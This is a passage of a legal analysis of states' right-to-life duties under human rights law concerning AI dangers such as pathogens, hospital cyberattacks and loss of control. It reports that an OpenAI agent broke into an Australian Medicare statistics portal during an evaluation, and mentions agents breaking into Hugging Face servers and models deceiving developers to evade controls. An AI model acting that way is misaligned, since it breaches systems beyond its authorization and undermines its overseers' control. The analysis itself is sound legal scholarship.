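Unlike the claim against the collider, which contradicted the accepted science, a claim about AI can rely on much of it. The claimant can cite the International AI Safety Report, developers' own risk classifications and tests by a British government institute. In the pathogen and hospital cases, this evidence would easily satisfy the German requirement of a conceivable connection.

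The loss-of-control case should also satisfy it, though only barely. The claimant can describe a mechanism and cite the oversight experiments and the Hugging Face attack. She would also have to answer the strongest objection, that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control permanently. AI developers have no natural record, like the billions of years of cosmic rays that CERN could cite, to show that more capable systems are harmless.

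Johnson's questions are also harder for AI developers than for CERN. No accepted theory predicts what a larger model will be able to do, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. The companies that assess the risk also earn money from the product. But many of the warnings come from inside the industry, so a court would have to consider whether commercial interest might lead a company to exaggerate its product's power as well as its safety.

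All this would help a claimant get a hearing, but the German decision sets only a minimum for an arguable complaint. Showing a conceivable route to disaster falls well short of showing a foreseeable threat to life. The fear of giving critics a veto over research would also weigh against a request to halt all AI training, but much less against a request for independent testing.

### Does General comment No. 36 reach civilian AI?

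The Human Rights Committee returned to weapons in 2018, in paragraphs 65 and 66 of General comment No. 36. Paragraph 65 requires states that study, develop, acquire or use weapons to consider the effect on the right to life. The Committee was concerned that autonomous weapons lack human compassion and judgement, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible for their use. It took the view that states should not develop and operate these weapons until someone has established that their use would be lawful. This comes close to the reversed burden of proof that writers on precaution have sought for AI in general, but it applies only to weapons. It would cover an army that builds a targeting system on a company's commercial AI model, but not the company's ordinary business of selling access to that model.

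Paragraph 66 is more promising because it concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states and non-state actors. The Committee singles out nuclear weapons, but "weapons of mass destruction" ordinarily includes biological and chemical ones. The paragraph does not mention civilian tools, so a government could argue that it covers pathogens and warheads but not software that answers questions about biology.

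That reading is too narrow, because a state cannot keep terrorists from acquiring a biological weapon by controlling only the finished weapon. Governments have long restricted laboratory equipment and technical knowledge that also have peaceful uses. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires states to control materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make such weapons, though its definition of these depends on existing treaties and control lists. The Committee likewise ties the duty in paragraph 66 to states' international obligations, so a government could argue that it has no further duty until those lists include AI models.

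The better view is that the paragraph applies to a civilian model to the extent that it gives real help in making a weapon of mass destruction. The state would then have to deal with that capability, for instance by requiring safeguards or restricting access, but could leave the model's other uses alone. No court or treaty body has decided this, and the duty depends on evidence of how much a given model helps. The paragraph offers little in the hospital case, because a cyberattack on a power supply is not usually considered a weapon of mass destruction, and almost nothing on loss of control, which can happen without anyone trying to acquire a weapon.

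## What must states find out, disclose and investigate?

A claimant who says that a state should have regulated AI more strictly has to persuade a court that the danger is real. She may need to show much less if she complains that the state never assessed the danger, kept what it knew from the people at risk, or failed to investigate when something went wrong. A court can find a breach of these procedural duties without deciding how likely a catastrophe is, so they may be the easiest to apply to AI. But they achieve less, because a state can assess the danger, publish the assessment and then let the activity go ahead.

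### Assessing the risk beforehand

In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (28 October 2025), two environmental organisations and six young people challenged ten oil and gas exploration licences that Norway had granted in the Barents Sea in 2016. Norway had not assessed how burning the exported fuel would affect the climate. The European Court of Human Rights examined the complaint only under Article 8 and thought it unnecessary to examine the right to life separately.

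The Court held that an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" environmental impact assessment must be done before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity. Whoever prepares it must act in good faith and use the best available science. For petroleum projects, the assessment must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations, and consult the public while "all options are still open".

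By the time of the judgment, the companies had given up all ten licences, and Norway argued that no emissions would result from them. The Court replied that the right to information is preventive, so it applies whether or not the harm later occurs. This is the most useful point for a claimant on AI, who could complain that no assessment was done even if the model turned out to be harmless.

The Court still ruled unanimously for Norway. It agreed that the process leading to the 2016 licences was "not fully comprehensive", but it looked at the Norwegian system as a whole. A company that finds oil cannot extract it until the government approves a development plan, and the Court was satisfied that Norway would assess the emissions at that stage. It relied on a ruling by Norway's Supreme Court, a recent opinion of the EFTA Court (which interprets European Economic Area law) and the government's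 assurances. But the ministry had apparently authorised several projects without assessing the emissions from burning the fuel, and a network of national human rights institutions told the Court that the ministry had only ever refused two development plans.

Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, criticise the Court for accepting a "fix it later" approach. They point out that by the development stage, companies have already located the deposits and are ready to extract them. The criticism applies at least as well to AI, since a developer that has spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to release it.

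Whether a state could postpone an assessment of AI depends on when the danger arises. Testing shortly before release may be early enough in the pathogen case, if someone has the power to stop the release, but it would be too late for a loss of control inside the laboratory. Norway could also point to a later stage at which its ministry had to grant or refuse approval, whereas the EU and American AI laws have no approval stage.

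*Greenpeace Nordic* does not require the state to do all the testing itself. In Norway, the oil company prepares the assessment for the development plan. The Court thought the legal requirement to use sufficient and up-to-date information protected against assessments made in bad faith. An AI developer's own tests could probably meet the standard if the law set requirements for their quality and an authority enforced them.

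Much of the *Greenpeace Nordic* judgment depends on climate law. The calculation of emissions and the comparison with climate obligations have no counterpart in AI, and the Court drew support from four recent advisory opinions, all on greenhouse gases. It described the rules from the Swiss climate case as a "new and special regime". But the Court had already established the basic duty in *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a gold mine that used cyanide, where it required appropriate investigations and studies before the authorities decided complex questions of environmental and economic policy. A claimant would do better to start from *Taşkın* and cite *Greenpeace Nordic* as a recent example. Even so, no court has applied either judgment to a non-environmental danger of the kind AI poses.

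### Telling people about the danger

The leading case on information is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998). It concerned forty residents of Manfredonia, in southern Italy, who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory. In 1976 an explosion there released several tonnes of solution containing arsenic trioxide, and 150 people went to hospital with acute arsenic poisoning. Italy classified the factory as high-risk in 1988. A decree that year required the local authorities to tell residents about the hazards, the safety measures and what to do in an accident, but the residents had still not received this information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

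The residents relied on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. The Court held that this article mainly stops governments from blocking information that others want to share, and did not oblige Italy to collect and publish information on its own initiative. But it unanimously found a violation of Article 8, because the residents had waited years for "essential information" about the risks of staying in the town. It did not examine the right to life under Article 2. Judge Jambrek, in his concurring opinion (1998), thought that withholding information about a real and foreseeable danger to health could also engage Article 2, and the Court later adopted this view in *Öneryıldız*.

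Nobody disputed the hazard in Manfredonia, and the authorities had the relevant information. Neither was true in *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case about two men who had served at the British nuclear tests of 1958. Mr McGinley was about 25 miles from five of the explosions, and Mr Egan was on a ship that the Ministry of Defence said was 60 miles from one. Both had to line up in the open. Nobody measured their individual exposure, and they later sought records that might show whether it had been dangerous.

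The Court accepted that the records might have reassured the men or helped them assess the danger. It held that when a government engages in hazardous activities that may have hidden effects on the health of those involved, it must provide an "effective and accessible procedure" for seeking all relevant and appropriate information. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the United Kingdom had met this duty because the men could have asked a pensions tribunal to order disclosure and had not done so. Three of the dissenters thought the men had a right to know what might happen to them "without having to ask".

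The dissenters' view suits AI better, because people can hardly request the results of a test they have never heard of. The Court moved partly towards this view in *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), holding that a man exposed to gas in military tests should not have had to go to court to get information about them. But both judgments concern people who were physically present when the state itself created the danger.

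*Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) is a more useful case on trade secrets. It concerned former North Sea divers who had suffered lasting damage to their health. Private diving companies used their own decompression tables, which set how quickly a diver may surface, and kept them confidential for competitive reasons. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because Norway had not made sure that divers received the information they needed to assess the risk. In *Guerra*, Italian law also forbade officials to reveal industrial secrets that they learned from safety reports, but the Court still found against Italy. A state therefore could not refuse to disclose a serious danger from an AI model simply because the developer considered its test results confidential.

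Security is a better reason for secrecy. A detailed evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain the very instructions that the evaluators were worried about. *McGinley and Egan* doesn't settle how far a state may go in withholding such material, since the British government said it had no security objection to releasing the radiation readings. A sensible division would be for the state to publish:

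- which dangerous capabilities the evaluators tested, and their main conclusions;
- what safeguards the developer has in place, and whether they worked in the tests;
- what hospitals, utilities or the public should do if the safeguards fail.

The questions, the model's answers and the ways around its safeguards could stay secret if an independent body had access to them and could check the published conclusions. This is an inference from the cases, and it fairly closely follows the Italian decree, which required mayors to disclose the risks, the conclusions on the factory's safety report and the emergency procedures.

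The duty is strongest when the state already holds the results, as the United Kingdom does when its AI Security Institute tests a model. It is also stronger when the people informed can use the information. A hospital that learns that AI agents can attack its power supply can buy better generators, but a member of the public who learns that experts disagree about losing control of AI can do very little. Providing information is not always enough. In *Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023), a case about waste in Campania, the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities had told residents about the risks of living there, but still found fault with how Italy had balanced the competing interests.

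### Investigating after a disaster or a near miss

After the methane explosion in *Öneryıldız*, Turkey prosecuted the mayors of Ümraniye and Istanbul for neglecting their duties, but not for their part in the deaths. A Turkish court convicted both and gave each a suspended fine worth less than ten euros. The European Court of Human Rights held that this response breached Article 2, even though the authorities had quickly established the cause of the explosion and identified those responsible.

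Under the judgment, civil, administrative or disciplinary proceedings may be enough if someone causes a death unintentionally. But criminal proceedings may be necessary if officials fully realised the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and failed to use their powers to prevent them. One reason is that often only the authorities know enough to establish what happened. Victims have no right to a conviction, but the national courts must be willing to examine whether those responsible for the danger are also responsible for the deaths.

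*Öneryıldız* was about officials, but in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), a Grand Chamber case about a man badly hurt in a car crash, the Court said that a criminal investigation may also be necessary where a private person is alleged to have deliberately and recklessly disregarded legal duties. This could cover an AI developer that ignored a safety rule and caused deaths, but it helps much less in a country with no AI law, where the developer may have no specific legal duty to disregard. The Court added that when it is unclear whether the harm was accidental, the authorities must investigate at least until they have established whether it was.

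*Tănase* also sets the threshold for applying Article 2 when nobody dies, and for applying it to survivors of disasters like the flood in *Kolyadenko*. Either an inherently dangerous activity must have put the person's life at real and imminent risk, or their injuries must have been seriously life-threatening. The less obvious the risk to life, the more the severity of the injuries matters. Mr Tănase's injuries were serious enough for Article 2 to apply, but Romania had not breached its duty to investigate.

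### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how much AI investigations may depend on the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any patient records.

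OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Officials noticed the email the next day. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after the email. Information Age also reports that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publicise the breach without mutual consent.

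On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Kwon accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said the company now notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

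Australia is not bound by the European Convention, but the *Tănase* test is still a useful comparison. The breach falls well short of that test because the agent took statistics and put nobody's life at risk. The Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life extends the duty to investigate to risks that never materialised, but only where someone used potentially lethal force. No right-to-life duty therefore required Australia's inquiry, which was a political choice.

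If patients had died, a parliamentary hearing would probably not be enough. A hearing has the advantage of being public, but a committee cannot decide who is legally responsible, and this one relied heavily on the company's own account. An effective investigation would need the agent's logs and independent experts who could interpret them. To be able to investigate deaths involving AI, a state should therefore require developers to keep these logs before anyone dies.

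### What developers have to report

Most existing rules would do little to reveal an incident like the Medicare breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but copying unpublished statistics, as happened in that breach, would be unlikely to meet its definition of a serious incident. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

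California's 15-day deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", and falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nothing reported about the Medicare agent suggests that it did this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so officials learn more from them than the people at risk do.

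Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. A rule covering any unauthorised access by an AI agent would have applied to the Medicare breach, and with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, the government would have known about it in August.

The table applies the *Tănase* threshold to a range of events. The answers are inferences because no court has considered an AI incident of this kind.

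| Event | Would the right to life require an investigation? |
|---|---|
| An agent copies non-public statistics from a Medicare portal | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | No, on the known facts |
| Tests show that an unreleased model gives expert help with pathogens | No, though the result is evidence of what the state knew |
| An agent cuts a hospital's power, but the generators start at once | Probably not, unless a patient came close to dying |
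| The generators fail and a patient on a ventilator barely survives | Probably yes |
| Patients die | Yes |

A government could learn most from the first three events while there is still time to prevent deaths, yet none of them triggers the duty to investigate. A claimant would have to rely instead on the framework duty, which under *Öneryıldız* requires the rules for a dangerous activity to include procedures for identifying shortcomings. A government that received reports of such incidents and ignored them would also find it harder to argue after a later disaster that it could not have known of the risk.

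## Who could bring a case, and against which states?

A court can reject a claim about AI without considering the danger, either because the claimant is not personally affected or because the court has no jurisdiction over the state. The European Court of Human Rights can give an individual a binding judgment, but only if she qualifies as a victim. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

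### Why the Convention excludes claims in the public interest

Under Article 34 of the European Convention, an applicant must claim to be the victim of a violation. This rules out the *actio popularis*, a claim in the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights explained in its Swiss climate judgment, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, that it normally decides whether the way a country's laws affected the applicant violated her rights, rather than reviewing those laws in the abstract.

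A direct victim is someone whom the state's act or omission has personally affected, and an indirect victim is usually a close relative. The Court also recognises potential victims, including people who may suffer a violation in the future, but only in "highly exceptional circumstances". They need "reasonable and convincing evidence", not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation is likely to affect them personally.

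These rules mainly hinder people who want the state to act before anyone is harmed. The Court noted in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that its special approach to climate cases does not affect people who complain of specific loss or damage they have already suffered.

### Why the Swiss women failed and their association succeeded

Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so under the ordinary rules almost anyone could have claimed to be a potential victim. The Court worried that a generous definition of a victim would let people use the courts to change general policy, upsetting the separation of powers, but a narrow one might leave nobody able to challenge even obvious government failures. The Court therefore made the test very strict for individuals and opened a separate route for associations.

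An individual in a climate case must show two things:

- **High exposure.** The consequences of the state's action or inaction, or the risk of them, must be significant for her in level and severity.
- **A pressing need for individual protection.** This need must arise because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The Court called this threshold "especially high". It considers how likely and how remote the harm is, whether the risk is local or general, and how vulnerable the applicant is.

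The four Swiss women had better evidence than most people could produce. One, who had a pacemaker, had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room. Another had asthma and a chronic lung disease, and a doctor certified that climate-related heatwaves had very probably made her condition worse. The Court accepted that older women were particularly susceptible to heat, but held that belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough to let them bring a case. It found that none of the women had a critical condition that they could not manage with the measures available in Switzerland or reasonable changes to their routines.

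Their association had to meet different criteria. It had to be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there, and its statutory aims had to include defending the human rights of its members or other affected people against climate change. It also had to be genuinely qualified and representative. The Court found that the association met all these criteria and did not require any member to pass the test for individuals.

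The Court justified this route on the practical grounds that climate cases are complex and expensive, and that associations can speak for people whom the political process represents poorly. It also relied on the UN climate treaty, which calls climate change a "common concern of humankind", and on the burden on later generations.

Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, argues that the Court could have treated climate risks as impending harm, as it has with environmental hazards. She doubts that any individual will be able to meet the test in practice. She also notes that in an earlier case, *Câmpeanu*, an association represented a particular man who was clearly a victim but had been unable to bring a case himself. The Swiss association did not have to name any such person.

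Judge Eicke objected that the Court had chosen "the worst of both worlds". In his view, an exceptional route for associations made sense only if individuals could never succeed, yet the majority had left that possibility open. Sefkow-Werner answers that the Court could decide the case before it without excluding every future individual. Her reply is a convincing defence of the judgment, but it does little to help an individual who has to meet the test.

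### Campania and the limits of the association route

Sefkow-Werner thought environmental cases were the most obvious place to extend the new route. Eight days after her article appeared, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend it in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste in Campania. By six votes to one, the Court rejected five associations' complaints. It held that an association cannot itself have a right to life, and that the special rule in *KlimaSeniorinnen* applied only to climate change. The associations' members could have applied in their own names, as other residents had done.

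Judge Serghides dissented on this point. He thought the distinction between climate change and pollution was technical, and that *KlimaSeniorinnen* had not ruled out special considerations in other cases. Pollution from waste also crosses borders, affects whole populations and burdens later generations.

Judge Krenc voted with the majority because he thought the result followed from the existing case law, but he too found the distinction artificial. He explained that the Court had allowed associations to bring climate cases because it had left individuals almost no way to bring them. In Campania, residents of the listed municipalities could qualify as victims without proving that the waste had made them ill.

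That explanation gives an AI safety association its best argument. If the danger threatens everyone and no individual can meet the test, an association may be the only possible applicant, as in climate cases. An association concerned about loss of control could make this argument more strongly than the Italian associations, whose members could point to polluted places where they lived. But no AI treaty contains anything like the "common concern" language on which the Court relied, and the majority in the Italian case showed no interest in extending the exception.

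Associations can still bring narrower claims in their own right. In the Italian case, the Court noted that, under certain conditions, it has recognised associations as victims when a state refuses them access to information the state already holds. An association might complain if the UK AI Security Institute refused to release its conclusions about a model, but it could not use that right of access to make the government regulate the model.

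### Individuals have kept losing

Applicants have brought 23 climate cases to the European Court of Human Rights since 2020, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Adaptation and Victim Status in ECtHR Climate Litigation* (2026). Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) reports that the Court issued five climate rulings in 2025 and still had not recognised any individual as a victim in such a case.

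One of these rulings was *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, in which three individuals and an association wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels or take equally effective measures. The Court rejected all four applicants in November 2025. Strasbourg Observers notes that they filed before *KlimaSeniorinnen* and so could not argue their case under the new criteria. One applicant, a farmer, also claimed that drought threatened her property. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on the case, the Court answered that she would not qualify as a victim even if the right to property applied.

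ECHR Blog (2025) concludes from the Austrian case that individuals need evidence of the general risk and medical evidence of how severely climate change affects them. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court had noted that the young applicants supplied no individual medical certificates of climate anxiety. An applicant anxious about AI would probably need at least the same evidence, and a diagnosis of anxiety would not in itself show that her life was at risk.

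Commentators disagree more about whether the Court was right than about what it has done. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) finds that the Austrian decision neither raised nor lowered the requirements. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) calls the outcome of the Court's approach paradoxical and too burdensome for individuals, because collective action is not always available. That criticism applies strongly to AI, because the Court has provided no collective route for AI cases.

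The next test is *Müllner v. Austria*, brought by a man with a condition that heat makes worse. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026). If he succeeds, the judgment will show how much personal vulnerability is enough to bring a case. That would help a claimant who is unusually vulnerable to an AI-related danger, but probably not one who faces the same risk as everyone else.

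### Who is specially exposed to a danger from AI?

The Court has not said that its climate test for individuals applies to AI. It might apply the older rule on future violations instead, but a claimant would still have to show why the danger affects her personally.

In the hospital case, the strongest claimant would be a patient who depends on a ventilator or dialysis. She could prove with medical records that she is more at risk from a power cut than her neighbours. She would also need evidence of a serious threat to the power supply and of inadequate backup. If a spare battery would keep her alive, the court could say, as it did of the Swiss women, that reasonable precautions remove the pressing need for protection.

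The pathogen case is harder. A person with a weakened immune system is more likely to die in a pandemic, but so are millions of others, and the Swiss judgment suggests that belonging to such a group is not enough. A government could also argue that nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would make or whom it would harm most. A claimant might do better if the evidence concerned a particular disease to which she was unusually vulnerable.

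Nobody seems to be more exposed than anyone else in the loss-of-control scenario, because age, health and address might make no difference if a system could kill everyone. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court refused to grant people victim status simply because they belonged to a class with a legitimate interest in ending the danger, since that class could include virtually anybody. Under this approach, if a danger threatens everyone equally, there may be nobody who can complain before the harm occurs.

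A claimant could answer that equal exposure does not make the danger any less personal, and cite the UN Human Rights Committee's decision on the Dutch missiles. The decision supports her on that point, but she would still have to show actual or imminent harm.

### What the main AI states have accepted

The table sets out the main treaties and complaints procedures. Governments can ratify treaties or change their declarations, so a claimant should check the official registers before filing.

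| Treaty or procedure | United States | China | United Kingdom | EU states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified in 1992 | Signed in 1998 but not ratified; applies in Hong Kong and Macau | Ratified | All have ratified |
| Individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee | No | No | No | All accept them |
| Inter-state complaints under Article 41 of the Covenant | Accepted | No | Accepted | Most accept them, but France does not |
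| European Convention, including individual and inter-state cases | Not a party | Not a party | Party | All are parties |
| American Convention | Signed but not ratified | Not a party | Not a party | Not parties |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed but not ratified | Ratified; no individual complaints | Ratified; no individual complaints | All have ratified; many accept individual complaints, including France and Germany |

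Individuals cannot complain about the United States to the Human Rights Committee, but organisations can send the Committee information for its periodic review of the country without showing that they are victims. The review ends in recommendations. China has not ratified the Covenant, so in China the Committee reviews only Hong Kong and Macau.

Article 33 of the European Convention also lets any state party bring a case against any other without being a victim itself. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court accepted that a state could challenge the mere existence of a law if the law was clear enough to make the breach immediately apparent. Ireland could therefore challenge Britain's AI rules even if no British resident qualified as a victim. Challenging the absence of a law would be harder. Governments have also mostly used this procedure for armed conflicts and serious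 political disputes.

Article 41 of the Covenant offers a weaker procedure, available only if both states have accepted it. It leads to talks and possibly a conciliation commission, but not to a binding judgment. No state is known to have used it. A government that wanted to raise AI safety with the United States would probably choose diplomacy, though a formal complaint could put the legal argument on record.

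### Does a state owe anything to people abroad?

A model built in one country can endanger people everywhere. Treaty bodies agree that a state has duties to people within its jurisdiction, but they disagree about when that jurisdiction covers people outside its territory.

The Human Rights Committee takes the broadest approach. Under paragraph 63 of General comment No. 36, a state's duties extend to people outside territory it controls if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Paragraph 22 applies a similar test to companies based in the state's territory. On this view, the United States would have to regulate a Californian developer whose model directly and foreseeably endangered people in France.

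The United States rejects this reading. Article 2 of the Covenant covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States argues that a person must meet both conditions. In 2004, however, the International Court of Justice held that the Covenant also applies when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad. That opinion concerned occupied territory, though, and does not establish that a state has jurisdiction over everyone a private company on its soil might harm.

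In a 2010 internal memorandum, Harold Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, disagreed with his government's position and said that the Covenant could apply to what American officials did abroad. But he thought the duty to protect people abroad from others was much narrower, so his opinion is of limited use in a case about a private AI company.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights came closer to the Committee's position in its 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, OC-23/17. It held that people abroad are within the jurisdiction of the state where the harm originates if that state effectively controls the activities that caused the harm and those activities are causally linked to the violation of their rights. The state does not have to control the victims or the place where they live.

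The Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted this approach in *Sacchi et al. v. Argentina* (2021). Sixteen children had complained about emissions from Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee accepted that states control emissions within their territory and could foresee harm to children elsewhere. It also accepted, for admissibility purposes, that the children had personally suffered significant harm. It still rejected their complaints because the children had not first used those states' courts.

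Control over the source suits AI development well because a government can inspect a laboratory, data centre or company within its borders. Causation is harder to establish in the pathogen case because the harm also depends on the user's own decisions. A system that escaped control directly from a laboratory would raise fewer causation problems, but its danger would be harder to prove in advance.

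According to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), six young people from Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states over heatwaves and wildfires, which they blamed partly on the other states' emissions. In *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Portugal had jurisdiction over them because they lived there, but rejected the argument that "exceptional circumstances" extended the other states' jurisdiction to them.

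According to Verfassungsblog, the Court held that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its decisions affect them. It also rejected arguments based on the special nature of climate change and the need for states to act together. University College Cork's *Agostinho v Portugal* explains that the claim against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not exhausted their remedies there.

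In *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts*, Rocha (2024) thinks this follows earlier European case law but leaves a gap in protection and conflicts with the approaches of the Inter-American Court and the Committee on the Rights of the Child. The European Court's concern is understandable, since a test based on effects could make every state answerable to people worldwide. But the practical burden may be smaller than it looks, because rules that make a London laboratory safe for people in Britain would usually protect people in France as well.

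For now, a British resident complaining about a developer in London can at least establish that she is within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction, while a French resident who faces the same danger probably cannot.

### A French resident and a Californian model

Suppose a woman in Lyon has strong evidence that an advanced AI model could help people make pathogens. A private company is building the model in California and plans to offer it in France. The table shows where each legal route would probably end. None of the bodies in the table has decided a right-to-life claim like hers.

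| Route | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| European Court, against the United States | At once: the United States is not a party |
| European Court, against France | France has jurisdiction, but she must first use French remedies and then prove victim status |
| European Court, against another European state that has helped the developer | Probably at jurisdiction, unless she has a closer link to that state than the effects of its decisions |
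| Human Rights Committee, against the United States | At once: the United States does not accept individual complaints |
| Human Rights Committee, against France | She must use French remedies and show actual or imminent harm; the Committee's views are not binding |
| Committee on the Rights of the Child | Not open to an adult; a child could complain about France, but not the United States |
| Inter-American Commission, against the United States | Possible in principle under the American Declaration of 1948, but she must normally use American remedies first and establish jurisdiction; at most she obtains recommendations |
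| Inter-state complaint by France under the Covenant | France must first accept the procedure, which could then lead to conciliation |

The woman could petition the Inter-American Commission against the United States, because the Commission can examine petitions against members of the Organization of American States that have not ratified the American Convention. The United States is a member but regards the American Declaration as non-binding. She could rely on OC-23/17 to argue that American control over the developer brings her within American jurisdiction. That would be a new use of an environmental opinion, and France does not belong to the Inter-American system.

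France is the most realistic state for her to bring a case against. The European Court adjusts a state's duty to the origin of the threat and to how far the state can reduce it, so France would not have to control training in California. She could ask France to restrict dangerous uses of the model on its territory, prepare hospitals for an outbreak and give the public essential information. France would reply that supervising such models is the European Commission's job, so public health measures would be the easier part of her claim.

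She would also have to choose where to complain. The European Court cannot consider an application that is substantially the same as one already submitted to a comparable international procedure, unless it contains relevant new information. France's reservation prevents the Human Rights Committee from considering a matter that another international procedure has already examined. If she went to the European Court first and lost, she might be unable to take her case to the Committee, which applies a more generous test of a reasonably foreseeable threat.

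## How do the Inter-American and African systems treat hazardous activities?

The Inter-American and African human rights bodies have heard cases about explosives, smelting, oil and toxic waste, and in some of them they required more of governments than the European Court of Human Rights has. Their decisions could help a claimant anywhere, because human rights courts draw on one another's decisions.

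### The duty of prevention in Velásquez Rodríguez

The Inter-American case law on dangers from private actors began with *Case of Velásquez-Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Honduras responsible for the disappearance of Manfredo Velásquez, a student who had been kidnapped. The Court reasoned that a state can also be responsible for a private person's act if the state did not exercise due diligence to prevent the act or respond to it.

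In the text published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the Court required "reasonable steps to prevent situations which are truly harmful" to protected rights, and applied the same reasoning to the right to life. It added that a government that does not seriously investigate abuses by private parties in a sense aids them. But a violation does not in itself prove that the state failed in its duty to prevent it.

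In *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia* (2006), a case about killings by paramilitaries, the Court limited the duty to situations of real and immediate danger to a particular person or group, much as *Osman* had. A claimant who relied on this test in a case about AI would face the same difficulties in the Americas as in Europe.

### The fireworks factory that nobody inspected

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Workers of the Fireworks Factory of Santo Antônio de Jesus v. Brazil* (2020). The factory was a group of sheds in fields in the state of Bahia, and most of the explosive material lay where people worked. The workers were mainly poor Afro-descendant women who earned half a real (then about 40 US cents) for every thousand fireworks. Children as young as six also worked there.

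On 11 December 1998 the factory exploded, killing 40 women, 19 girls and a boy. Six people survived, including a baby born prematurely because of the explosion. The American Convention had bound Brazil since 1992, but Brazil had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only the day before the explosion.

The municipality and the army ministry had licensed the factory. Its army certificate, issued in December 1995, allowed it to store 20,000 kilograms of potassium nitrate and 2,500 kilograms of black powder. There was no record of any official inspecting it in the following three years. A court convicted one of the owners in 1996 over an earlier explosion. Two days after the disaster, an army officer visited the site and confirmed that the factory had been storing materials in breach of the safety rules.

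Brazil argued that nobody had proved its agents consented to anything unlawful, and that nobody had specifically notified the inspecting authorities of violations at the factory. It also said it could not guarantee supervision of every establishment in such a large country.

The Court accepted that a state is not responsible for everything private individuals do. But it held that states must regulate, supervise and monitor dangerous activities that pose significant risks to life, and it cited *Öneryıldız* in support. It found that Brazil had adequate rules for fireworks but had failed to enforce them. Because the state had licensed the factory, it knew what the factory did and had a clear duty to supervise it. The Court thought the danger called for the highest possible level of supervision. It concluded that the failure to inspect had contributed to the explosion and violated the right to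 life of the 60 people who died.

This reasoning would help a claimant in an AI case because the Court found it enough that officials knew the nature of the business, and did not ask whether they had been warned about this particular factory. A regulator that has registered a frontier developer, or received notice of a model with systemic risk, also knows what the company is doing, so it could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody had reported a problem. Brazil's argument about the number of establishments would also be weak for AI, since so few companies train the most capable models.

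The comparison with AI is limited, however, because Brazilian law already classified fireworks as hazardous and everyone knew they could explode. A government that has not classified frontier AI as dangerous could argue that registering a developer did not reveal a significant risk to life. This argument would be strongest for loss of control, because experts still dispute whether that danger exists.

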